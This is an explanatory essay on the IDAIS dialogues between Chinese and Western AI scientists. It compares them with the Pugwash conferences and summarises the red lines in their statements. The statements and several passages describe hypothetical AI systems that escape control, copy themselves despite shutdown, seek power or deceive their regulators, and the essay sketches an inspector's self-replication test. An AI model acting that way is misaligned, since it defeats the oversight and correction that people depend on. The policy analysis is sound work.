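# Closed-door dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists that issue joint statements on AI risk

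## What is a closed-door scientist dialogue?

A closed-door scientist dialogue is a small, invitation-only meeting at which researchers from rival countries talk privately about a shared danger, then publish a joint statement under their own names. The Safe AI Forum runs one such series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), in which Chinese and Western scientists have met five times since October 2023 to discuss extreme risks from AI. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought Soviet and Western scientists together in a similar way over their concerns about nuclear weapons.

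### Two days in Beijing

On 10 and 11 March 2024, computer scientists and governance scholars met at the Aman Summer Palace, a Beijing hotel, for the second IDAIS meeting. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that then housed the Safe AI Forum, described the event in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). On the first day, the participants compared research agendas, discussed possible regulation and wrote a text recommending limits that no AI system should cross. On the second day, they took their proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads, among them Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI.

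According to FAR.AI, the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but it neither named nor quoted any of them. The Financial Times article *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* went further and treated the officials' presence as a sign of tacit official endorsement. That is possible, but officials also attend briefings just to learn what people think.

AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, counted 24 signatories to the text. Two held senior posts at Chinese AI developers: Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. The newsletter called this notable because neither had previously expressed major concerns about such risks. It also noted that the text has no binding requirements, so the signatures did not commit either company to anything.

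### Invitation, private talk, joint drafting, public signatures

Those four features define the format, and each has a purpose and a price.

Organisers invite people they expect to work productively together. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for people who run such events, advises choosing participants who "will engage constructively" and follow the norms of the meeting. (Heide was himself involved in this work, as press contact for the first IDAIS meeting and later as leader of the Safe AI Forum.) The advice is sensible, but agreement among people chosen partly for their readiness to cooperate is weaker evidence of what AI scientists in general believe.

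Private discussions usually follow the Chatham House Rule, named after the London policy institute. Under the institute's published wording, participants "are free to use the information received" but may not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or of any other participant. Someone could report that one scientist doubted whether a proposed shutdown rule would work, but could not name the scientist or say that they came from a Shanghai laboratory. The organisers' published accounts of IDAIS meetings similarly give the topics and the signatories but do not attribute anything said in a session to a particular person. Scientists who sign a statement give up part of the anonymity that the Rule offers, because their signatures show that they took part.

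In joint drafting, the participants write the statement themselves. At the London meeting in April 2026, they drafted and signed one within three days, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Joint drafting lets participants object to a sentence they could not defend at home, whereas they could only accept or reject a finished text.

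These dialogues produce a consensus statement, which named people publish after a meeting as their shared view. Guest and colleagues thought that keeping attendance secret would lower the political risk of coming, while publicity could lend the participants credibility, and they left the choice to organisers. They were more confident that publishing something would be useful. If American and Chinese developers each expect the other to ignore safety, both may hold back from measures they would otherwise take. A joint statement can create common knowledge, in which each side knows that the other's experts are worried and that its own worry is visible too. This mechanism is plausible, but it works only if decision-makers read the statement and believe the signatures.

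### Track two and its neighbours

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track one talks are between governments. In September 2026, for instance, US and Chinese officials agreed to keep talking about AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

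In a track two dialogue, people from rival states talk unofficially, speaking for themselves and not for their governments. In a track 1.5 dialogue, some government officials also take part, but in a personal capacity. Experts at the US Institute of Peace say track 1.5 lets officials go beyond their talking points and try out ideas before these enter the policy process. They say track two discussions can be more open because officials are absent, and that participants usually know their government's position but don't have to defend it. Talks can also move between tracks. The negotiations behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as track two and finished as track one, or official, talks.

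IDAIS generally counts as track two. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) classifies it that way, as does *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. The label fits the first day in Beijing better than the second, which officials attended. It also fits some participants better than others, because people who speak in an unofficial capacity can still have close ties to government. The Safe AI Forum's partner for the Beijing meeting was the Beijing Academy of AI, which Guest and colleagues describe as a quasi-government organisation with money from the central government and the city. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants to have closer government ties on average than American ones, and warned that this may limit what the Chinese participants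 can say.

The longer-term hope is that repeated meetings will build an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about a problem and influence policy in several countries. Guest and colleagues cite nuclear arms control as a case where such networks seem to have helped.

### Three terms in the statements

A red line is a capability that an AI system must never have, or an action it must never take, whoever builds it. One example from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Beijing text, is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. Applying the same limits to laboratories in California and Beijing matters for diplomacy.

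Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the systems it refers to keep changing. In October 2023, the signatories of the first statement wrote that frontier systems could produce convincing misinformation and might soon help terrorists develop weapons (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). By April 2026, the London signatories were describing frontier systems that finish in hours coding work that would take expert teams weeks (Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*, 2026).

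Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. A system that keeps copying itself to new machines after its operators have tried to shut it down is out of control, even if nobody involved meant any harm. In misuse, by contrast, the system does what its user asks, such as when a criminal directs it to break into a hospital's network.

### Petition, summit and scientific report

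Three other formats are easily confused with a closed-door dialogue because they also produce public texts about AI risk, often with some of the same people.

| Format | Who takes part | Who writes the text | What a name on it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-door dialogue | Invited individuals | The participants | This person shares the view |
| Open petition | Anyone who wishes to sign | The organisers, in advance | This person agrees with a finished text |
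| Summit | Governments | Official negotiators | This state endorses the text |
| Commissioned scientific report | Experts working for a sponsor | A lead author and many contributors | This expert contributed to the assessment |

An open petition can collect far more signatures than a meeting could, but the signers don't help write it. Some statements combine the two approaches. For example, the AIxBio Global Forum, a group of experts on AI and biology, issued a statement, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) then invited readers of its website to sign it as well.

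At a summit, states sign the statement, which gives the signatures more weight but makes them harder to get. In November 2023, 28 nations including China agreed to broad commitments at the British government's AI Safety Summit. Siddiqui and colleagues note that China did not join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed the companies' pledges there. Scientists who speak only for themselves can sometimes sign when their governments will not, but their signatures carry less weight because no ministry has to act on them.

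A commissioned scientific report is meant instead to establish what the evidence supports. The British government commissioned one from Bengio at the 2023 summit, with the backing of the countries present, as it announced in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). The second edition of the resulting International AI Safety Report came out in February 2026. It had more than 100 authors and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy, and it made no specific policy recommendations. An IDAIS statement, by contrast, is a few pages from a few dozen people and consists largely of recommendations. The two formats can still involve the same people, since Bengio leads the report and also co-founded IDAIS.

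### Why China and the United States

IDAIS has had signatories from Canada, Britain, Singapore and elsewhere, but the format is useful mainly between the United States and China. They lead in building powerful AI, and their relationship is strained enough that cooperation on safety is unlikely to arise without help. Guest and colleagues gave this reason in 2023, and it still holds. Chan Ho-him of the Associated Press, in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), described each government as increasingly suspicious of the other's AI strategy. Washington accused China of extracting capabilities from American systems, and Beijing accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

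A dialogue among scientists draws on working relationships that the US and Chinese governments have been slow to build. AI was not on the agenda of a meeting between the two presidents until 2023. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), US and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other pair of countries, and China has been the largest partner of US researchers since 2017. But most American work on AI safety still has no foreign co-author.

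The five IDAIS meetings so far are these:

| Meeting | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Oxford | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | 18–20 October 2023 |
| IDAIS-Beijing | Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 |
| IDAIS-Venice | Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | 5–8 September 2024 |
| IDAIS-Shanghai | Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 |
| IDAIS-London | Royal Society, London | 17–19 April 2026 |

Sources differ on where and when the meeting in the first entry took place. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an article in Noema Magazine, places it at Bletchley Park, but the organisers' announcement gives Ditchley Park. The mistake is understandable, because the British government's summit took place at Bletchley Park and the scientists published their statement on 31 October 2023, just before the summit opened. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate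 extreme risks* lists that date beside Ditchley Park, as though the scientists had met that day. The Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote on 31 October that they had met "earlier this month", and ITU gives the exact days.

### Three grounds for accepting a decision

The people who sign these statements are unelected, and the statements are not binding. Whether they deserve weight depends on their legitimacy, which can rest on three grounds.

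Input legitimacy depends on who took part in a decision. Residents of an apartment block may accept a noise rule they dislike because every household had a vote. For a scientist dialogue, input legitimacy depends on who was invited and whose concerns were left out, which can change the agenda. Before a United Nations dialogue on AI governance, organisers gathered more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings, a Washington think tank, reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If a meeting includes only one kind of participant, they may never learn that others have different priorities.

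Throughput legitimacy depends on how people reached the decision. A student may accept a failing grade because the examiners marked every paper without seeing names, followed a published scheme and would have heard an appeal. For IDAIS, the relevant questions are who wrote the first draft, how the group settled disagreements and whether outsiders can find this out.

Output legitimacy depends on whether a decision works. Commuters rarely ask who drew up the train timetable, or how, as long as the trains arrive on time. A consensus statement has output legitimacy if it leads governments or developers to do something that makes AI safer.

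Privacy involves the clearest trade-off. Guest and colleagues favoured confidentiality for unofficial dialogues because it lets people speak more freely, which should improve the discussion. They also conceded that it may reduce accountability "in significant and harmful ways", and thought it might do more harm than good in meetings between governments. They also cite the 1975 Asilomar Conference, where scientists proposed safety guidelines for recombinant DNA. Its main organiser, Paul Berg, let journalists attend, and he came to think that their presence had made the recommendations more legitimate because it kept the conference from looking like a secret meeting.

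## What did the Pugwash conferences do, and what did privacy gain them?

The Pugwash conferences grew out of a public appeal that the philosopher Bertrand Russell read aloud in London on 9 July 1955. It warned that the hydrogen bomb threatened the future of the human race, asked governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to "assemble in conference". The signatories included Albert Einstein and the French physicist and communist Frédéric Joliot-Curie. Only one, Leopold Infeld of Poland, came from the Eastern bloc (Kraft and Sachse 2020). Kraft and Sachse's book, *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, collects studies of how Pugwash worked in the United States, the Soviet Union, China and several European countries.

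The conference took two years to arrange. Russell's circle first planned it for New Delhi, but the Suez crisis of 1956 prevented that. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American industrialist, then paid for the scientists to meet from 7 to 10 July 1957 at his house in Pugwash, a fishing village in Nova Scotia. Russell did not attend but sent a recorded message, according to McMaster University Library's *The First Pugwash Conference*.

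### The 1957 meeting and its twenty names

On the Nobel Prize website, *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* puts the number of participants at 22. Seven were American, three Soviet, three Japanese, two British and two Canadian, and one each came from Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. Kraft and Sachse count four Soviet scientists instead of three, and *Anne Eaton on 1957 Conference*, a letter that Eaton's hostess, Anne Eaton (1957), wrote to her father, also mentions four people arriving from Moscow. The fourth may have come as an aide. The physicist Eric Burhop also attended, but he agreed with Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat that he shouldn't count as a participant, because his left-wing politics would have made the meeting look less balanced.

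The scientists divided into three committees, and the closing text, Thinkers Lodge's *Statement of International Meeting of Scientists at Pugwash, Canada, July 1957* (1957), summarises their conclusions. The committee on nuclear hazards estimated the harm from fallout (the radioactive dust from bomb tests) and found it small beside the natural hazards people already face. This was milder than the 1955 appeal, which had described fallout as a grave risk. The committee still wanted governments to monitor fallout closely, because some areas received far more than the average. It expected a general nuclear war to kill hundreds of millions of people outright. The scientists probably did some real work at the meeting, and one of the better signs of this is that they reported a fallout estimate that did not help their own campaign.

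The committee on arms control thought a sudden growth of trust was unrealistic and that "even small agreements covering limited fields" could matter a great deal. It saw the greatest danger in a war between two small countries that drew in the United States and the Soviet Union on opposite sides. The third committee, on the responsibilities of scientists, urged them to inform the public and help make national policy.

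According to its text, the scientists "whose names are below" adopted the statement unanimously, which would be true even if others had refused to sign. It has 20 names, omitting one American and one Canadian who are on the Nobel website's list. The missing American is Leo Szilard, a physicist who had worked on the wartime atomic bomb project. He was certainly present, and the statement does not include a reason for his absence from the list. He may have objected to the text or disliked signing statements at all. In *Leo Szilard: The First Pugwash*, written that August, he dwelt on the informal discussions, where a man could "respond with a frown or a smile without having to say anything".

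The signatories said they had tried to avoid technical points that one of the two blocs would find unwelcome, and that their political differences made it hard to agree on a statement about anything controversial. They thought the discussion had achieved more than the statement, by showing them where they agreed and disagreed.

### Who spoke for Pugwash

In December 1957 a five-member Continuing Committee took charge. Its members were Russell, Rotblat, the British physicist Cecil Powell, the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch and the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. According to Kraft and Sachse, the committee chose the venues, the programme and the guests, often on personal recommendation, and a scientist who attended one year could not count on an invitation the next. In 1958 it grew to nine members, three each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union.

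The third conference, held in Kitzbühel and Vienna in September 1958, produced the Vienna Declaration, the fullest early account of Pugwash's purpose. Rabinowitch and Rotblat helped revise it through several drafts. Its six pages cover the need to end war, the arms race, the hazards of bomb tests, and the duties of scientists. The declaration rests on the claim that scientists from different countries "easily find a common basis of understanding" despite their politics. Kraft and Sachse call this an indispensable myth. Participants argued along national lines throughout, and more so during crises. The leaders knew that the ideal was mostly out of reach, but it gave scientists a reason to come, and perhaps to return after a bad meeting.

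As the conferences became regular, the Continuing Committee began issuing statements on their behalf. The newsletter that Pugwash (1963) issued after that year's conference in Dubrovnik contains the committee's press statement and a separate list of participants, so readers could not tell whether a particular physicist on the list agreed with the statement. In 1957, being named on the statement had meant agreeing with it, and IDAIS has kept to that practice.

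The conferences' growth may explain the change. By 1962, scientists from 25 countries had attended at least one. In *Pugwash 1962*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (1962) described the two held in England that year as very different in purpose and character. The August meeting in Cambridge was small and informal and kept to the subject of disarmament, in the older tradition. The September meeting in London, the tenth Pugwash conference, did not follow that tradition. Getting everyone at a large conference to agree on one text would have been much harder than it was for the group in Eaton's house.

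The committee also built a culture of discretion. It enforced what Kraft and Sachse call Chatham House rules, chose good hotels and set aside small rooms for private conversations. It did much of its work in person or by telephone, and its minutes are often little more than an agenda. This culture also served to discipline participants. In the early 1960s the committee came to regard the chemist Linus Pauling, Szilard and Russell, whose public appeal had led to the organisation's founding, as troublesome for different reasons, and all three became less involved.

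Privacy gave the conferences access to governments. After the Moscow conference of 1960, the American and British governments began to see Pugwash as useful and to send people they trusted. Henry Kissinger and the American science adviser Jerome Wiesner attended, as did Solly Zuckerman and John Cockcroft from Britain. They could hear a Soviet idea and put it to a minister the following week. They could also do so without their governments having to respond to the Soviets, which is hard to arrange in formal negotiations.

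### Sealed boxes and the 1963 test ban

The best-documented case of an idea travelling this way concerns underground nuclear tests. These shake the earth much as small earthquakes do, and in the early 1960s scientists could not always distinguish the two using distant seismographs. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet Union feared that the inspectors would spy.

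Scientists at the London conference of September 1962 discussed a way round this, which became known as the "black box". A country would let others place sealed, automatic seismic stations in earthquake-prone areas of its territory. According to the March 1963 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, an international body or the other side would have some control over the equipment and data collection. Instruments close to a tremor record it more clearly than distant ones, and no foreigners would need to live beside them.

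Three weeks after the conference ended on 7 September, Khrushchev told Kennedy in a letter (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962) that the Soviet Union could accept such stations, including two or three on the territory of each nuclear state. He pointed out that both American and Soviet participants had approved the suggestion. "So it appears that the scientists are already in agreement", he wrote, and he thought the governments could now move quickly. Kennedy read from the letter to his advisers the following day, according to the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*.

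In his reply of 8 October, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, Kennedy called the Pugwash suggestions worth developing. But his scientists thought that two or three stations were far too few and that even a good network would leave some tremors unexplained, so he still wanted a modest number of inspections. The British government took much the same view. In November, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan told Parliament that the boxes might reduce the number of unidentified tremors but "would not in themselves dispose of the need for verification" (Hansard, 1962).

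By December the two sides were bargaining over details. Khrushchev named three places for stations. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, objected that all three were outside the areas with the most earthquakes, where stations would be most useful for telling an earthquake from a bomb. In January, Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. The number of inspections was harder to settle. Washington had lowered its demand from 12 to 20 a year to eight to ten, while Moscow offered two or three. Hansard's *Nuclear Tests* records that by February a British member of Parliament was describing a deadlock between three inspections and seven or eight.

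Governments never closed that gap. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. This matters for how much credit Pugwash deserves, because its best-documented idea, the boxes, was a solution for underground tests only. Khrushchev wrote in his September letter that national means of detection were good enough for the other three environments, and that the United States now accepted this.

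British Pugwash (2025), the organisation's British branch, nevertheless tells the story of the black box in a passage on how Pugwash has been "widely credited with laying the foundations" for the test ban and several other treaties. The letters show only that an idea from a scientists' meeting reached both leaders within about a month, and that they took it seriously and negotiated over it. It may also have helped keep them talking. But American records published by the National Security Archive point to other pressures behind Washington's position, including world opinion, allies and the fear that more countries would build the bomb. The American journalist Norman Cousins was another unofficial channel, carrying messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 until August 1963.

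It isn't clear who came up with the black box. Khrushchev credited two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney. Macmillan spoke of three Americans and three Soviets. Kennedy mentioned the two Britons in October, but in December he wrote that the plan had reached him as a Soviet proposal. Politics explains some of this, since each leader had reasons to prefer one author to another, but the closed sessions also made the question hard to settle. When Kissinger gave his own account of the scheme in the New York Times, Rotblat replied in a letter to the paper. He called it a simple matter of checking records but promised to keep to "the agreed procedure about public comments on these conferences", according to the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117635*.

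Kennedy's December letter also shows how easily a government can disregard a statement signed by its country's scientists. He told Khrushchev that the Americans who signed the black-box statement had spoken as individuals, had not consulted responsible officials and included no seismologists, and that their agreement meant only that the idea deserved more study. Khrushchev had treated the signatures as evidence that the two sides were close, and Kennedy was entitled to reject that interpretation. The Americans had been free to agree with Soviet colleagues because they represented only themselves, which also allowed Kennedy to set their agreement aside.

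### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The other famous claim concerns anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. In 1964, American scientists tried to persuade Soviet colleagues that these systems were dangerous, even though they were defensive. They argued that a determined opponent could always get through, and that each side would respond to the other's defences by building more missiles, so both would spend heavily and end up with larger arsenals but no more safety. The Americans proposed a treaty to limit ABM systems, according to the physicist Frank von Hippel, who describes these talks as an informal back channel between the governments. He mentions two high-level Soviet scientists, one of them Lev Artsimovich, who sat on the Continuing Committee from 1963.

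Eight years later the two governments signed the ABM Treaty. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista uses what he calls the "paradox of state strength" to explain how a conversation among physicists could have contributed. American scientists could criticise policy openly but might never get near the people who made it. Soviet scientists had little freedom to dissent, but the state had chosen the ones who went to Pugwash, and several had direct links to the Kremlin. Convincing one well-placed Soviet academician might therefore influence policy more than convincing many American professors.

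The mechanism is believable, but the written evidence that it worked here is thinner than for the black boxes. The strongest claim comes from Mikhail Millionshchikov, a Soviet physicist active in Pugwash. In 1972 he drafted a memorandum for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences on the first 15 years of the conferences. Slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quote from the memorandum and list the agreements he traced to Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty, the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention. The memorandum is valuable because it dates from the period and comes from the Soviet side. But Millionshchikov was reporting to his superiors on an activity he had helped to run, and such reports rarely conclude that the activity achieved little.

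Scientists also made the same argument outside Pugwash. A Soviet-American study group on disarmament, which had grown out of Pugwash, discussed arms control separately. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists travelled to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for an ABM treaty, according to Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers*. If American scientists did change Soviet leaders' minds, Pugwash deserves part of the credit, but it is hard to say how much.

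Heads of government discussed the black boxes, a Pugwash idea, by name in their letters, but the idea did not lead to an agreement on underground tests. The missile defence treaty did what the scientists had asked, though the evidence linking it to their request relies more on recollection and historians' reconstruction. The 1964 conversations probably helped, but this evidence does not establish that Pugwash laid the treaty's foundations.

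### Credit, money and suspicion

Evangelista has made the fullest case for Pugwash. His 1999 book, *Unarmed Forces*, follows Soviet policy from Khrushchev to Gorbachev and beyond. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, call it the seminal work on the subject and say it highlights the part Pugwash played in preparing the ABM Treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The reviewer in *Physics Today* found its argument powerful, but the publisher's summary concedes that many observers think such groups had a negligible influence. Evangelista also found less in the Soviet archives than one might hope, according to notes of a 1994 conversation (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy).

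Emanuel Adler, another political scientist, discussed Pugwash in 1992 as part of the story of epistemic communities in arms control. He compared it to a telephone switchboard through which people in different countries made and kept their connections. This claim is more modest than crediting Pugwash with writing a treaty, and easier to defend. Pugwash and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for "efforts to diminish the part played by nuclear arms". Such efforts can deserve a prize whether or not they succeed, so the award is weaker evidence of Pugwash's influence than it may appear.

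The historians in Kraft and Sachse's volume doubt that anyone can measure Pugwash's influence with the records that exist, though they don't argue that it was a failure. They blame this difficulty partly on the secrecy around nuclear policy and partly on Pugwash's own preference for talking over writing. They suggest looking at other signs of importance, such as how long it has lasted, but longevity is a poor substitute because organisations survive for many reasons unrelated to whether they work. In 2018 Kraft, Nehring and Sachse judged that Pugwash had arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly, which seems about right.

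The conferences needed Eaton's money to start, but to keep going they had to show that they no longer took it. In its letterhead text of March 1959, the Pugwash Continuing Committee (1959) acknowledged his financial support for the early meetings. But Eaton was a friend of Khrushchev, called publicly for cooperation with the Soviet Union and attacked American foreign policy. In a 1958 television interview he likened the FBI to the Gestapo. American foundations grew reluctant to fund anything connected with him, and in 1960 the American members of the committee told newspapers that he would attend future conferences only as a guest.

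Soviet participants posed a different problem because their state selected them as politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Western critics concluded that scientists who campaigned for arms control were helping Soviet foreign policy, knowingly or not. Moscow did see Pugwash as a way to advance its interests, and Pugwash's Western leaders knew it. They accepted the arrangement because a Soviet scientist with no connection to the Kremlin would have been less useful to them. That is a fair defence as long as everyone in the room understands those connections. Still, a British signature on a statement showed what the scientist believed, while a Soviet one might also show what Moscow was willing to have said.

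Western scientists who took part came under suspicion at home. The historian Paul Rubinson, who wrote on the United States for the 2020 volume, shows that officials distrusted American participants and that fear of communist sympathies made funding scarce. The Pugwash leaders responded by using the word "peace" carefully, because many people in the West heard it as Soviet propaganda, and by trying to invite Western scientists from the political right as well as the left. Confidentiality can't have eased the suspicion, because a closed meeting with communists is easy to describe as a plot, and participants who have promised not to quote each other can say little in reply.

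### What carries over to AI

IDAIS participants have appealed to the Cold War precedent, and some of it applies well to AI. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants in AI dialogues to have closer government ties, as Soviet participants in Pugwash did. If Evangelista is right, those ties are useful as well as awkward. Guest and colleagues also warn that outsiders may accuse American and Chinese participants of dealing improperly with adversaries, or that officials may see the talks as unauthorised foreign policy. They advise finding non-partisan funding and inviting people from third countries, and Eaton's story is a good reason to take the funding advice seriously. Chinese involvement also has a precedent, since the physicist Chou Pei-yuan signed the 1957 statement.

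The largest difference is who controls the technology. In 1962 only governments could test nuclear weapons, so an idea about testing had to reach a handful of leaders, and the black box proposal reached two of them within weeks. Companies build most frontier AI. No physicist at Pugwash could have cancelled a bomb test, but the head of an AI company can delay a model or order more safety testing without waiting for a treaty, and a few company heads have signed IDAIS statements. However, there are more of them to persuade than there were leaders in 1962, and they compete within each country as well as across the Pacific. Gardels argues that huge investments have put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only disinterested scientists have the moral weight to correct this. His argument fits Pugwash's academics better than a group that includes executives of AI developers.

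In AI, it is also harder to discuss safety without revealing secrets. Two physicists could discuss how to detect an explosion without explaining how to build a warhead, but an AI researcher who describes how to make a model follow instructions more reliably may also be describing how to make it more useful. Guest and colleagues worry that dialogues could spread such knowledge, which might speed up development or make companies unwilling to let their staff attend. They suggest banning the sharing of technical specifics and focusing on conceptual questions. This would reduce the risk, but it would also exclude the engineering detail that something like the black box depends on.

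Scientists in the AI dialogues may also have less time. Eight years passed between the 1964 conversations about missile defence and the 1972 treaty. IDAIS has existed for only three, so the absence of an AI treaty tells us little about whether the format works. But the number of warheads and the physics behind them changed slowly enough that an argument from 1964 was still relevant in 1972, and we shouldn't expect an argument about today's AI systems to stay relevant that long.

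The comparison is least encouraging on verification. The superpowers banned the tests that each could detect from its own territory, but not underground tests, which they couldn't reliably detect that way. Training an AI model looks much more like an underground test, because it happens inside a building, on computers that may be doing something harmless the next day. The statement from the 2024 IDAIS meeting in Venice, which Gardels reprints, lists possible remedies, including independent audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. A monitoring device inside a rival's data centre would be much like the sealed seismograph, and would probably meet the same objection about spying. The Venice participants called for funds to develop these methods, so they did not think the methods were ready.

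AI poses a further difficulty because it is less clear what to measure. The seismologists knew they wanted to measure the movement of the ground, though they disagreed about how confidently they could interpret it. A red line on AI may concern what a system can do, and the Venice statement concedes that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. A chip could report how much computing a developer had used without revealing whether the resulting system could copy itself or deceive its operators. Scientists would first have to agree on what evidence would show that a system had crossed the line, and governments would then have to agree on how much access to give each other to collect it.

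## What have the five AI dialogues asked for?

At all five IDAIS meetings, the signatories asked for outside checks on the most capable AI systems, but almost everything else in their statements has changed. In 2023 they wanted governments to be able to shut down any system that crossed a red line. By April 2026 they were mainly worried about criminals and terrorists using AI to break into computers or design diseases, and their statement no longer used the phrase "red line".

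### Register, audit, shut down

The Oxford statement of October 2023 is one page long, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI published it in full. Its signatories believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades, and they described several risks. People could misuse frontier systems, whose safety filters were easy to bypass. Future systems could escape human control. Even systems that worked as intended could "destabilize or disempower existing institutions". The Beijing, Venice and London texts do not mention this last risk, which is unfortunate because no test of an individual model would reveal it.

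Most of the demands were for governments. They should require anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above a certain level of capability to register it, even if it is a modified copy of an open-source model. They should also track AI incidents and monitor large data centres, which would help them notice unregistered developers. Independent auditors would examine how safe frontier models were and how well developers protected their information. Developers would also have to tell the authorities how they expected a system to behave in outside tests and after release, and repeated wrong predictions would show that a developer did not understand its own system.

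The harshest demand was that operators immediately terminate any system that crossed a red line, along with every copy of it. The signatories had not yet said what the red lines were. A company could comply if the model ran only on its own servers, but not if it was an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, nobody can contain such a model after its release, and others can retrain it to get around its safeguards. The Oxford signatories wanted governments to cooperate on building a shutdown capability, but they did not explain how anyone would find and delete copies on thousands of private computers.

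Developers of the most advanced models would have to satisfy regulators, both during training and before release, that the system would not cross a red line. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped convene the meeting, said more bluntly in the announcement that developers who couldn't demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

The signatories also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and government agencies to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. Compliance would be hard to audit because the same research can make a model both safer and more useful, so a company could meet much of the target by relabelling work it already does.

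### Five lines for every system

In Beijing five months later, the signatories supplied the definitions that the Oxford text lacked. They proposed five red lines:

1. On replication and improvement, no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Creating a new system of similar or greater ability also counts.
2. On power seeking, no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
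3. On weapons, no system should substantially improve anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. On cyberattacks, no system should be able to carry out an attack on its own that causes serious financial losses or comparable harm.
5. On deception, no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross one of the other lines, or how likely it is to do so.

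The wording matters for enforcement. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit an ability, even if the system never uses it. The line on power seeking prohibits conduct, so a system that could seize power but never tries has not crossed it. The weapons line depends on what people can do with the system's help, so the same model might be dangerous in the hands of a trained virologist but not a novice.

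To enforce the lines, the signatories again asked for registration, this time of large training runs as well as models. Governments would then know about the most advanced AI within their borders and could restrict the distribution and operation of dangerous models. National regulators would adopt similar rules, and international auditors would check whether each country's rules met a global standard. Only countries that passed would have access to global markets.

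So the auditors would examine a country's laws, and the country's own regulators would examine the models. If a country let its developers release systems without testing whether they could help someone build a weapon, its companies could lose their foreign customers, which would give them a reason to want stricter rules at home. But that threat would have little effect on a military laboratory with nothing to export, or on a developer that gives its models away. The United States and China would also have to accept outside judgment of their laws, and IDAIS's Beijing statement gives no reason to think they would.

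The Beijing signatories defined the lines and put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show that their systems would not cross them, for example through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They kept the one-third target for spending but left out the Oxford rule that operators must terminate a system that crosses a line, and they did not specify what should happen to such a system instead.

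### Could an inspector check them?

The signatories wanted workable tests before there was a meaningful risk of any system crossing a line. A test for replication, for example, would have to help an inspector decide whether a new model can copy itself.

The inspector sets up a closed network with two computers. The first stores the model's parameters and runs the model as an agent, meaning it can issue commands as well as write text. The second computer is empty and locked. The inspector gives the agent a task, offers no help and checks whether a working copy of the model appears on the second computer.

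If the inspector tells the agent to copy itself, a person has arguably approved the copying, and the red line concerns only unapproved copying. If the inspector gives it an unrelated task, the agent may fail to copy itself only because it had no reason to try. A sensible inspector would run both tests, using the first to check whether the agent can copy itself and the second to check whether it is inclined to.

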